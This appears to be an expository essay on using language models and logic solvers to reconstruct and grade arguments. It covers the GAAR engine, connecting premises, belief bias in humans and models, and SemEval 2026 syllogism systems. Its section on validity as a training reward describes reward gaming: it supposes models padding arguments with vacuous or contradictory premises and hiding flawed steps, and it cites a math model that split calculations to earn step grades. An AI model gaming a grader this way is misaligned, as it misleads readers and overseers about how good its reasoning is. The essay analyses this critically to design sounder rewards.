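3. *Translation.* The model puts each line into first-order logic, which has symbols for "all" and "some" as well as "and", "not" and "if". It also writes a key to the symbols.
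4. *Solver check and pruning.* A solver, a program that runs the satisfiability test automatically, checks whether the conclusion follows. If it does, the engine deletes any premise that no proof of the conclusion needs.
5. *Back-translation.* The model turns the formulas back into English, using the key.
6. *Faithfulness.* A model judges whether the result is accurate (the lines say what the author meant), complete (no essential premise is missing) and parsimonious (no premise is unnecessary). If it fails, the model's criticisms go back to stage 2.

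Ryu and colleagues illustrate the process with a short argument for abortion. We allow contraception, it runs, and abortion also prevents the development of a potential human being, so we should allow abortion too. The author adds that the analogy is even closer for the morning-after pill. At stage 1, the model detected the informal fallacy of false equivalence, which means treating two things as alike when they differ in a way that matters. It then produced this reconstruction, slightly shortened here:

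1. We allow contraception.
2. Contraception prevents the development of a potential human being.
3. Abortion prevents the development of a potential human being.
4. Whatever prevents this has the morally relevant property.
5. If two practices have that property and we allow one of them, we should allow the other.
6. The morning-after pill is very similar to early abortion.
7. So we should allow abortion.

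In the translation, *L*(*x*) stood for "we allow/should allow *x*", *M*(*x*) for "*x* has the morally relevant property", *C* for contraception and *A* for abortion. Line 1 became *L*(*C*), the conclusion became *L*(*A*), and line 5 became

∀*x*∀*y*[(*M*(*x*) & *M*(*y*) & *L*(*x*)) → *L*(*y*)].

The solver passed the argument, and the engine deleted line 6 because the proof didn't use it. But the letter *L* stood for both what we do allow and what we should allow, an equivocation the solver could not detect because it received only the letter. Back-translation exposed the equivocation by printing the conclusion as "We allow (or should allow) abortion", and the judge objected that the author had meant only "should". The judge also found lines 4 and 5 too general because they would also apply to abstinence.

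The second attempt used separate letters for "allow" and "should allow" and replaced the two general lines with narrower ones. The new line 4 is that if contraception and abortion both prevent the development of a potential human being, they are relevantly similar in that respect. Line 5 is now that if they are relevantly similar in that respect and we allow contraception, then we should allow abortion. The judge accepted this version.

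The narrower line 5 may be closer to what the author meant, but it is harder to criticise. The first version implied that if we allow contraception, we should also allow forced sterilisation, since both prevent the development of potential human beings. An opponent could have used that as a counterexample. The narrower version has implications only for contraception and abortion. It asserts the equivalence that the model had flagged as a fallacy, and the reconstruction no longer includes the comparison with the morning-after pill, which the author offered to make the equivalence plausible.

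### How good the reconstructions are

Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with AAR and with language models given one prompt and no feedback. Both engines ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. A judge model compared each method's reconstructions with GAAR's for faithfulness. The last column gives the share of comparisons that the other method won, excluding ties, so 50% would mean it was as faithful as GAAR.

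| Method | Valid | Wins against GAAR on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GAAR, 60 schemes | 100% | 46.5% |
| GAAR, four general types | 100% | (baseline) |

GAAR is clearly more faithful than AAR, but hardly more faithful than the best prompted model. Its main advantage over prompting is validity, but that comparison was uneven. The engines could try again after a failure, while the prompted models had one attempt. GAAR's instructions at the solver stage also told the model to add any missing premise that the proof needed, whereas the prompted models' instructions for checking their work forbade adding or changing a premise.

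Some of the prompted models' failures were probably trivial. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu and colleagues give the example of a reviewer's complaint that a paper lacked insight into key questions. A one-attempt reconstruction of the complaint failed the check because it omitted an obvious connection between its premises, although they considered it faithful if a reader took that connection for granted. AAR's version passed, partly because it included the premise that a paper which fails to provide insights on key questions lacks insights on key questions.

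A human expert checked 209 of GAAR's translations into logic and found 207 correct. The model had written the sentences to be translated, so they were tidier than a philosopher's prose. An expert agreed with the faithfulness judge in 89.5% of the comparisons checked. That judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that ran the engines, so it may have favoured its own wording.

The judge's instructions also varied. Inside GAAR, it had to prefer the strongest sensible reading of the argument and keep any premise that bridged a gap in the logic. In the final comparison, it had to penalise premises that repaired gaps the author had left open. Both instructions are reasonable, but a reconstruction can satisfy one and fail the other.

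The researchers used GAAR to build Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 arguments with their reconstructions. The arguments average 269 words and come from debate handbooks, a debate website, a *New York Times* column, and earlier research on persuasion and language models. The reconstructions average about eight premises, about 41% of them implicit, so the model typically supplied about three of the eight premises on which the grade depends.

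### Connecting premises

A score of 100% for validity reveals little about the original arguments, because one extra line can make any argument valid. Here is a bad argument with such a line added:

1. Many goldfish are orange.
2. If many goldfish are orange, then fish have moral status.
3. So fish have moral status.

Line 2 is a connecting premise, which is added to say "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". The step to line 3 passes only because of it, and would pass whatever lines 1 and 3 were about. Ryu and colleagues rely on earlier work in informal logic for the claim that any non-deductive argument can take this form, and they give GAAR templates for doing this. The template for inference to the best explanation ends with the line "if we observe these facts and *H* explains them, then *H* is true". It doesn't consider rival explanations, so a wet lawn could be used to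 prove that it rained or that the sprinkler ran.

The connecting premise is also the weakest addition that makes the argument valid. Suppose adding some other claim *X* would make it valid. Then whenever *X* is true, the original premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false, which is all the connecting premise means in first-order logic. So *X* implies the connecting premise, and anyone who rejects the connecting premise must reject every such *X* too.

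But people who agree about a step can disagree about its connecting premise. A believer and a sceptic about the moral status of fish can agree that the colour of goldfish is irrelevant to it, and would both reject the step from line 1 to line 3 on its own. In first-order logic, line 2 is false if line 1 is true and fish lack moral status, and true otherwise. The believer therefore has to call line 2 true and the sceptic has to call it false, so adding the premise replaces a judgement they shared with their dispute about fish.

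Arguinas contains less silly examples. For one of them, Ryu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 insert an appeal to authority into a model-written argument against mandatory vaccination. According to the inserted passage, the immunologist Anthony Fauci has said that a free society can't force people into medical procedures. GAAR's reconstruction adds the premise that if Fauci says this, mandatory vaccination policies should be rejected. This premise makes the argument valid and turns the weak appeal to authority into a questionable premise.

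Another argument in the dataset commits a formal fallacy. Its premises are that cultures would diverge widely on moral issues if there were no objective moral absolutes, and that they do diverge widely. Its conclusion is that there are no such absolutes. GAAR left this argument invalid, though it could have made it valid by adding the premise "if cultures diverge widely, there are no absolutes". It could also have reported the appeal to Fauci as a bad step. Which of these arguments failed depended on how a language model had classified the fallacies before the solver ran.

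The vaccination argument also has a second line of support, in which four premises about bodily autonomy, public trust, differences in individual risk and less intrusive alternatives lead to the same conclusion through their own connecting premise. GAAR's code finds every minimal set of premises that proves the conclusion, then merges the sets into one list. A developer who kept the sets separate could show that the conclusion follows even without the appeal to Fauci.

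### What the Tortoise said to Achilles

Adding a premise can replace a disputed inference, but it can't replace inference altogether. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue that the author of *Alice in Wonderland* published in 1895, has the two characters discuss a step from Euclid:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third line.
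- (Z) So those two sides are equal to one another.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but asks Achilles to force it, logically, to accept the conclusion, Z. Achilles asks it to grant C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, has him write it down as another premise, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles replies that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write that down too, as D. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has recorded a thousand and one steps and has several million to go.

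The dialogue received no replies in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017), but is now a classic of the philosophy of logic. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* draws the usual lesson that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. However many premises an argument has, someone still has to draw the conclusion from them. GAAR avoids the regress because the solver's rules are built in. After the model adds a connecting premise, the solver only has to apply the rule for inferring "*Q*" from "*P*" and "if *P*, then *Q*". Passing the goldfish argument therefore confirms only that rule, not any claim about goldfish.

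Unlike the line about orange goldfish, Carroll's C adds nothing to the argument, because Z already follows from A and B. A grader could check for this difference by deleting the connecting premise and running the solver again. If the argument still passes, the premise was redundant. Otherwise, the premise contains an assumption that the original author needed and may not have defended. The test would flag the goldfish argument, but it would also flag every good inductive argument.

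### Should every argument be rewritten as a deductive one?

Leo Groarke, a philosopher who works on informal logic, defends the general practice of treating everyday arguments as attempts at deduction. One of his examples, quoted by Shecaira (2018), is "Jones is a politician, so he is not to be trusted." Groarke considers it normal practice to supply the unstated premise, which is presumably that politicians are not to be trusted. *Logical Dialectics* (2002) reports that he also appeals to Occam's razor, since a theory with only deductive arguments is simpler than one that also includes inductive arguments. He thinks that arguments should be assessed by their role in a dialogue as well as by their validity.

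This practice helps critics. Once "politicians are not to be trusted" is stated as a premise, they can test it by looking for an honest politician. Someone who demands validity but won't add premises has to call most everyday arguments bad.

In *Problems in Argument Analysis and Evaluation* (first published in 1987), Govier thinks that asking whether an argument is valid is often the wrong question. Her example is the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's case against simply learning to live with inflation. He argued that inflation leads to social inequities and instability, makes contracts hard to arrange and causes difficulties in international trade. These reasons give some support to the conclusion that we should refuse to accept inflation, but they don't prove it.

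A connecting premise would misrepresent how Galbraith's reasons support his conclusion. If the premise is "if inflation has all these effects, we should not accept it", and an economist refutes the point about trade, the conclusion no longer follows from the remaining premises. In the original argument, the other reasons would still support the conclusion, only somewhat less strongly. GAAR could instead give each reason its own connecting premise, but that would make each reason sufficient by itself, which Galbraith did not claim either.

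In a 2017 note on her chapter *Is a Theory of Argument Possible*, Govier adds that a clear reconstruction need not be accurate. She says people now apply deductivism more often than they profess it, as an ad hoc way to decide which premises are missing. AAR's low score for faithfulness supports her warning, since it came partly from forcing inductive arguments into a deductive form. Better instructions can reduce the distortion, as GAAR's score shows, but GAAR still writes inductive arguments in a deductive form.

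David Godden takes an intermediate position. According to Bermejo-Luque (2020), he separates the view that an inference must be deductive to be good from the view that everyday arguments should be interpreted as deductive. *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy* (Godden 2005) argues that a deductive reconstruction is justified only if the arguer is aiming at a deductive standard, or ought to be, and that this depends partly on facts about the arguer. Van Inwagen was aiming at that standard when he wrote out the consequence argument as a proof, but someone who cites the behaviour of a hooked fish as evidence that fish can suffer probably isn't.

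For checking steps, Groarke's method is a good way to find out what an argument takes for granted. Govier's objections are compatible with that use, but they count against treating the validity of the rewritten argument as a measure of how good the original is.

### How much probability a valid argument passes on

When the premises of a valid argument are merely probable, a theorem limits how doubtful the conclusion can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) defines the uncertainty of a claim, *U*, as 1 minus its probability. For a valid argument with premises *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ and conclusion *C*,

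*U*(*C*) ≤ *U*(*P*₁) + … + *U*(*P*ₙ).

This is because if *C* is false, at least one premise must be false, and the probability that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of each premise's probability of being false.

Two readers can agree that an argument is valid and still disagree about how probable its conclusion must be. If an argument has eight premises, about the average in Arguinas, and one reader gives each a probability of 0.9, the uncertainties add up to 0.8, so the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.2. If the other reader gives each premise 0.99, the guaranteed minimum is 0.92.

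The conclusion's probability is at least 0.2 and may be much higher. If the premises are independent, the probability that all eight are true is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, and the conclusion is at least that probable. It could also be true for reasons that the argument doesn't mention. Its probability is as low as 0.2 only when no two premises can be false together and the conclusion is false whenever one of them is. A lottery comes close to this. Each of a thousand tickets has a 99.9% probability of losing, but if one ticket must win, the conclusion that they will all lose is certainly false. Adams and Levine (1975) point out that such a result requires a large number of premises.

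Adding a premise doesn't always make the conclusion much more doubtful. A trivial connecting premise, such as the one about papers that lack insights, adds almost nothing to the total uncertainty. Premises that can stand in for each other also count for less. Suppose a conclusion needs one premise with an uncertainty of 1/11 and either of two others, each with an uncertainty of 2/11. The three uncertainties add up to 5/11, but a refined version of the theorem gives the two interchangeable premises half weight, which lowers the limit on the conclusion's uncertainty to 3/11.

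The theorem also applies to connecting premises, but their probabilities can be misleading. Suppose a premise is only 10% likely to be true and, if true, would make the conclusion only 50% likely, which is weak support. Yet the connecting premise has a probability of 0.95, because it is false only if the premise is true and the conclusion false, which has a probability of 0.05. A grader who saw only the 0.95 might think the step was strong.

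### Training models on reconstructions

Ryu and colleagues also asked whether learning to reconstruct arguments makes a model better at other tasks. They trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to reproduce the reconstructions in Arguinas, then trained them on seven tests of critical thinking. For comparison, they trained the same models on the tests alone. Scores are percentages, either accuracy or F1 depending on the test.

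| Test | 4B, test only | 4B, Arguinas first | 8B, test only | 8B, Arguinas first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing argument quality | 39.4 | 41.0 | 35.0 | 37.8 |
| Comparing how convincing arguments are | 92.4 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| Persuasiveness in debates | 53.8 | 56.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Novelty of a conclusion | 52.0 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| Choosing an implicit premise | 86.5 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 92.6 |
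| Legal arguments (civil procedure) | 47.2 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 62.9 |
| Logical reading comprehension | 74.1 | 79.0 | 84.5 | 85.4 |

Every score rose, though several rose only slightly. The legal gains were the largest, but that test has just 98 questions. Training on AAAC, an older dataset of arguments generated from logical formulas, produced most of the same legal gain, with the larger model reaching 61.6. On reading comprehension, the smaller model reached 78.3 after training on only the text of the arguments in Arguinas, without the reconstructions. The same training left the larger model slightly below its starting point, so the reconstructions seem to help, but by less than the full gains in the table.

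The quality of the reconstructions mattered too. When the researchers replaced them with drafts that GAAR had written before any feedback on faithfulness, the average gain on four of the tests was smaller. Including arguments with fallacies lowered performance, and the researchers left such arguments out of the main experiments. They attribute the lower performance to the tests, which mostly contain arguments without fallacies. A model intended to find flaws in philosophical arguments would need some fallacious arguments in its training.

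The results were more mixed for models that had already learned to follow instructions and received no training on the tests. One 4-billion-parameter model improved on five of the seven tests but fell very slightly on reading comprehension and from 65.4 to 61.8 on the legal test, which has so few questions that a handful of answers could account for the fall. A 7-billion-parameter model improved on six, including the legal test, but got worse at judging novelty.

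After training on Arguinas, the larger model from the table produced valid reconstructions 95% of the time, compared with 26% for the ordinary release of the same model, which had not seen the dataset. But the judge preferred the ordinary model's reconstructions for faithfulness in 64% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. This may be partly because the judge's instructions penalised premises that repaired an author's logic. Validity and faithfulness do conflict, however, when an argument has a gap, because a valid reconstruction cannot preserve the gap.

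### Validity as a training reward

Ryu and colleagues trained models to imitate reconstructions. They did not reward a model for validity, so we have to infer the likely effects of such a reward from how the check works.

Most directly, models would learn to add connecting premises. An argument from the premise that goldfish are orange to the conclusion that fish have moral status would then get full marks, and so would an argument from the same premise to the opposite conclusion. Once a model had learned to do this, all its arguments would get the same reward, so further training would not teach it to prefer good arguments to bad ones. A model that lacked connecting premises could use contradictory ones instead, from which anything follows. The solver code that Ryu and colleagues published checks the premises together with the denial of the conclusion but never checks whether the premises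 are consistent on their own. AAR rejected proofs in which the conclusion was already among the premises, but the instructions for GAAR's solver check don't mention this. Both problems are easy to fix, but it would be harder to stop a model from choosing vague symbols, such as an *L* that means both "allow" and "should allow".

A validity reward would also discourage honest inductive reasoning. A model would get no reward for arguing that the behaviour of fish is evidence that they probably suffer, but it would get the full reward if it added the premise that all animals that behave this way suffer. A reader might mistake that premise for an established fact.

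When a model reconstructs somebody else's argument, rewarding faithfulness would help, because the judge could compare the reconstruction with the original and reject invented premises. But the developer should not also reward validity. If the original reasoning was bad, a faithful reconstruction will be invalid, and the reader needs to know that. Rewarding validity would encourage the model to hide the mistake. The judge would also have to stay reliable when the model is trained to score well with it, and it already disagreed with a human expert in about one comparison in ten.

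When a model writes its own argument, there is no original to be faithful to. The model can include a connecting premise from the start, and any accurate reconstruction will have to keep that premise. Requiring faithfulness therefore does not prevent the goldfish argument when the model is the author.

Disclosing premises would help more in that case. A developer could require the model to list every contested premise its conclusion depends on and to mark those that are merely connecting premises. Readers could then apply their own probabilities, or ask for a connecting premise to be replaced with a general principle, which they could test against other cases. The requirement would work better as a condition for any reward than as a score to maximise. If longer lists earned more, the model could split its premises into trivial pieces, as a model trained on step grades in mathematics did with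 its calculations. If shorter lists earned more, it could pack several claims into one long premise. A shorter list also doesn't indicate a better argument. The argument that fish have moral status because they can suffer depends on two contested premises, while the argument from the colour of goldfish depends on only one.

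## Judges who confuse validity with belief

A logic solver receives only symbols, so the subject of a conclusion can't affect its result. But a person or language model that grades an argument in prose has to read the conclusion and may already have an opinion about it. Psychologists have studied since the 1920s whether people can set such opinions aside.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested this with syllogisms, arguments whose two premises and conclusion relate three categories. They could make a believable conclusion unbelievable by swapping two of the categories, without changing the logical form. The table gives a lightly reworded example of each type of argument and the share of 24 students who accepted arguments of that type.

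| Type | Example | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
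| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

The two middle arguments have the same premises. The second is valid because if some cigarettes are cheap and nothing addictive is, those cheap cigarettes aren't addictive. The third is invalid because its premises could still be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, but its conclusion would be false, since every addictive thing would be a cigarette. Almost every student accepted the third argument. This is an example of the content effect, the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because its conclusion is not.

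The instructions told students to assume that the information was true and to say "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. In a later experiment with 32 students, the researchers stressed this requirement more and repeated it at the end. Acceptance rates, in the table's order, were 91%, 53%, 67% and 6%. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, also found that 157 participants answered more slowly and less accurately when validity and believability conflicted.

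Some of the students in the 1983 study thought aloud. About a quarter of the time, they went from a premise to the conclusion. In those cases they accepted 54% of the invalid but believable arguments, compared with 73% when they mentioned only the conclusion. Showing graders the premises first might therefore help a little, although the better reasoners may simply have preferred that order.

Individual students were also inconsistent. Each of the 32 judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one, nine accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other. So a grader who passes one test of this kind may well fail another.

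Belief influenced judgments of invalid arguments more than judgments of valid ones. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is "selective scrutiny", in which people check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. The other is "misinterpreted necessity", in which people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and may accept one that is merely compatible with the premises. If scrutiny is selective, a panel of graders with opposing views would catch more mistakes, because each side would check the arguments it disliked. If people misunderstand necessity, graders need training in logic. Evans and colleagues thought selective scrutiny fitted their recordings less well, because even students who considered the premises were more biased on invalid arguments.

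### The content effect in language models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms from ten chains of categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. One valid syllogism has the premises that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, and concludes that some dogs are cats. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on part of this set.

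Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be a judge's accuracy on the four types of argument, in the order of the table above. The researchers measured the content effect as

CE = ½[(*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*)].

The content effect is 0 for a judge who ignores the conclusion's plausibility and 1 for a judge who considers only that. When Qwen2.5 32B had to answer immediately, its accuracies were 100%, 61%, 68% and 98%, which gives a content effect of about 0.35. The same formula gives 0.65 for the 24 students, though they read different arguments.

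The next table compares immediate answers with answers that followed step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, immediate | CE, immediate | Accuracy, step by step | CE, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 0.42 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82% | 0.35 | 95% | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87% | 0.13 | 95% | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87% | 0.18 | 97% | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 91% | 0.06 | 96% | 0.06 |

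Reasoning step by step removed most of the content effect in most models, but Qwen3 32B became more accurate without becoming less biased. With reasoning, it still labelled 99% of the valid arguments with plausible conclusions as valid, but only 87% of those with implausible ones.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as a model processes text. They averaged the activations for arguments that the model judged valid and subtracted the average for arguments it judged invalid, which gave a direction from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction from "false" to "true" in the same way, using single statements such as "all evergreens are pines".

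The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in the two models the researchers examined most closely. As a control, they compared the validity direction with directions for two other distinctions, one of them between harmful and harmless requests, and found similarities between −0.17 and 0.13.

The researchers next added or subtracted the truth direction in a model's activations while it judged arguments, always to push against its original verdict. They also used the validity direction to push verdicts about truth. In every model except Qwen3 4B, they found a layer where such an intervention flipped more than three quarters of the verdicts. Models whose truth and validity directions were more similar also tended to have larger content effects. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites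 separate research with the compatible result that components encoding beliefs can contaminate a model's circuit for syllogisms.

Step-by-step reasoning did not make the models' directions for validity and truth any less similar. It seems to improve the models' verdicts without separating the two internally, so the content effect could return on arguments that are harder to reason through.

To separate judgments of validity from judgments of truth, Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activations on the truth task from those on the validity task and added a scaled-up version of the difference to one layer. This reduced Qwen2.5 32B's content effect from 0.35 to 0.07, but its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model still misjudged nearly one argument in five, though its mistakes depended much less on whether the conclusion was believable. Removing this bias is therefore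 not enough to make a model a reliable step grader.

They suspect that the training data cause the problem. Most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so models are rarely trained on valid arguments with false ones. If they are right, philosophy could be useful training material, because philosophers often state an opponent's argument in valid form to reject one of its premises.

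### From cigarettes to contested conclusions

Nearly everyone agrees that cigarettes are addictive, so a researcher can predict which way belief will push a judge. In philosophy the direction depends on the judge. Consider an invalid variant of the fish argument:

1. Only beings that can suffer have moral status.
2. Fish can suffer.
3. So fish have moral status.

Line 1 makes suffering necessary for moral status but doesn't say it is enough. A reader who already believes that fish have moral status might miss this, while a sceptic would be more likely to notice. With the valid argument, which starts from "whatever can suffer has moral status", the sceptic would be more likely to make a mistake. A panel's average grade would then depend partly on how many sceptics were on it.

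Philosophical convictions may also be stronger or weaker than beliefs about cigarettes. The unbelievable conclusions in the 1983 study were only mildly unbelievable, rated about 3 on a seven-point scale, while the believable ones were rated about 6. Evans and colleagues thought this difference might explain why belief had less influence on valid arguments. If so, a philosopher who finds a conclusion outrageous might reject even more than half of the valid arguments for it. But the students had no experience with syllogisms, and a trained philosopher would probably make fewer mistakes.

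Psychologists have tested people on arguments with political and emotional content. The 1983 paper cites studies from the 1940s to the 1960s on personal convictions, attitudes toward Russia and the emotional value of conclusions, but it criticizes most of the older literature. Some studies, for example, had badly worded problems or no tests of statistical significance, and others had people rate believability and validity in the same session. The paper's own passages covered topics like foreign aid and the link between wealth and hard work, but their conclusions were factual, such as that some millionaires are not rich.

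The syllogisms about labradors and canines contain no moral claims either. They show that belief can affect a model's judgement of validity, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in an argument about abortion. To measure it, a developer could ask the model which contested claims it accepts, then give it valid and invalid arguments for those claims and for their denials. The model's own answers, rather than facts about the world, would determine which conclusions count as believable. The same design would work for people if they stated their views in a separate session.

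Disbelief in a conclusion can also be good evidence of a hidden mistake. Someone who is 95% sure that an argument's premises are all true, but only 5% sure of its conclusion, can't consistently call the argument valid, because the conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as its premises taken together. The referees who rejected van Inwagen's consequence argument may have reasoned this way. Suspecting a mistake is a good reason to check the steps again, but it doesn't identify a faulty step.

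### Replacing words with letters

A developer can hide an argument's subject by replacing its content words with letters. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" becomes "all X need Y, Z need Y, so Z are X". The judge can no longer find the conclusion believable or unbelievable, so the mistake is easier to see.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, applied this idea by training a 7-billion-parameter model on syllogisms in which placeholders replaced real things. The model judged 96% of the test arguments correctly.

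In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to activations. They ran each syllogism through a model twice, once in words and once with letters, then trained small networks to predict the letter version's activations from those of the word version. When the model later reads a new argument in words, these networks shift its activations toward the predicted ones.

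Their measure penalises bias by multiplying overall accuracy by 1 minus the gap between accuracy on arguments where logic and plausibility agree and accuracy on arguments where they conflict. A model with 80% accuracy overall, 95% where they agree and 65% where they conflict would score 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%. Across six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the average score on English arguments rose from 58% to 97%. The score reached 96% with fine-tuning, but only 72% when the models were asked to reason step by step.

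These results may partly reflect familiarity with the test, because all the arguments had one of 24 logical forms and the researchers did not keep any forms out of training. The training also used only English, and the improvement was much smaller in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, where the average rose from 52% to 68%.

Replacing real words with nonsense is another way to hide an argument's subject. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, gave ten models the same problems in plain English and in words borrowed from Lewis Carroll, such as "every rath is mimsy". Average accuracy in judging what logically followed was 83.0% in English and 84.4% in nonsense. This small difference is consistent with the other studies, because the English sentences included "every monkey is asleep" and "Hazel drank", which a reader has no reason to believe or disbelieve, so there was little bias for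 the nonsense words to remove.

In philosophy, replacing words with letters can make a valid step look invalid. "Fish can suffer, so fish are conscious" follows if suffering requires consciousness by definition, but with letters it becomes "F are G, so F are H", which is invalid. To keep the step, someone has to add the premise "whatever can suffer is conscious" and then decide whether it is a definition or a contested claim. Letters can also hide an equivocation, as when GAAR used *L* for both "allow" and "should allow".

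### Translating the argument into logic

One of the 2026 tasks in SemEval, a long-running series of language-processing competitions, was to separate the form of an argument from its content. Teams had to judge whether syllogisms were valid when their conclusions might agree or conflict with what people know about the world. One example concludes from "not all canines are fish" and "no fish are mammals" that "every canine is a mammal", which is true but doesn't follow. Some parts of the task added irrelevant premises or languages other than English.

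*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's entry, in which a small language model, Qwen3 4B, translates each sentence into logical symbols and a theorem prover checks whether the argument is valid. The paper compares three ways of dividing the work, using about 500 training arguments. The content effect here is measured in percentage points and also includes any general tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid".

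| Who does what | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the English argument | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Model translates, then model judges the formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| Model translates, then prover judges the formulas | 95.8% | 2.3 |

Translation alone did not help the model. One reason may be that the formulas kept readable names such as "electronicdevice", which still revealed the argument's topic to the model, whereas the prover treats them as arbitrary labels. The researchers also had the model translate one sentence at a time, hoping this would make it less likely to adjust the premises to fit the conclusion. Translating the whole argument at once worked just as well, but the precaution might matter more for a long argument with a controversial conclusion.

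Only two of the system's 21 errors on these arguments were clear mistranslations. Ten came from wrong labels in the dataset, and nine from sentences or argument forms that the organisers' traditional logic treats differently. For example, one argument has the premises "It is not true that any flower is a plant" and that all roses are flowers, and the conclusion that some roses are not plants. If the first premise means that no flower is a plant, the argument is valid, assuming there are roses. If it means only that not every flower is a plant, the argument is invalid. The prover can't determine which reading is intended.

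In *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) achieved a perfect combined score by identifying each syllogism's form and looking it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Philosophers can't use such a table, because their arguments don't come in a fixed set of forms.

Kartáč and colleagues also warn against reading too much into small content effects. Even an unbiased judge will do slightly better on one type of argument than another by chance. If its accuracy is *a* and the test has *N* arguments of each type, the expected content effect is about

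200 √(*a*(1 − *a*)/(π*N*)).

The English test had about 48 arguments of each type, so an unbiased judge with 98% accuracy would show a content effect of about 2.3 points on average, just by chance. Only four submissions to that part of the competition had an effect too large to explain by chance. A test of philosophical graders would need many more arguments to detect a small bias.

### Asking for a countermodel

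A grader who fails a step can be asked to prove that it is invalid. A countermodel does this by describing a small imaginary world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Here is one for the invalid fish argument. Let *S* be the set of beings that can suffer, *M* the set with moral status, and *f* a particular fish. The argument is

∀*x*(*Mx* → *Sx*), *Sf*, so *Mf*.

Suppose the world contains just two beings, 0 and 1. The fish *f* is 0, both beings can suffer, and only 1 has moral status:

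- *f* = 0
- *S* = {0, 1}
- *M* = {1}

The only being in *M* is 1, which is also in *S*, so the first premise is true. The fish, 0, is in *S*, so the second premise is true. But 0 is not in *M*, so the conclusion is false. Someone certain that fish have moral status can check this as easily as a sceptic can, because the example isn't about real fish.

The valid fish argument has no countermodel, so a sceptic who wants to reject it has to accept the step as valid and dispute a premise.

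Requiring a countermodel for every verdict of "invalid" therefore protects valid arguments with unwelcome conclusions. But a grader can still pass an invalid argument with a welcome conclusion, because a verdict of "valid" requires no evidence. The students tested in 1983 were even more likely to make this mistake. The grader should also have to give a proof for every verdict of "valid", or at least try to build a countermodel first.

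Rabern and colleagues tested whether models can do this work. In the first task, models chose which of six conclusions followed from a set of premises. In the second, they translated sentences into symbols, and in the third, they built countermodels with three objects for arguments already in symbols. A solver checked the translations and countermodels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, using the English versions of the first two tasks.

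| Model | Judging what follows | Translating | Building countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86 | 69 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 72 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 79 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94 | 76 | 42 |
| Qwen3 32B | 97 | 85 | 89 |
| OpenAI o3 | 99 | 94 | 99 |

Most of the models were far better at judging whether a conclusion followed than at justifying a verdict of "invalid". Requiring them to give a countermodel would have made them nearly useless as graders, because they would have failed to support most of their correct rejections. The two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3 32B and o3, did well on everything. Stronger models have appeared since, so an inability to build small countermodels is probably no longer the main obstacle.

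The problems used only a simple part of logic, without identity or words such as "necessarily". When an argument depends on such words, as Gödel's does, graders who disagree about the right logic may also disagree about which countermodels are allowed. The method also doesn't help with inductive steps, because even good ones have countermodels.

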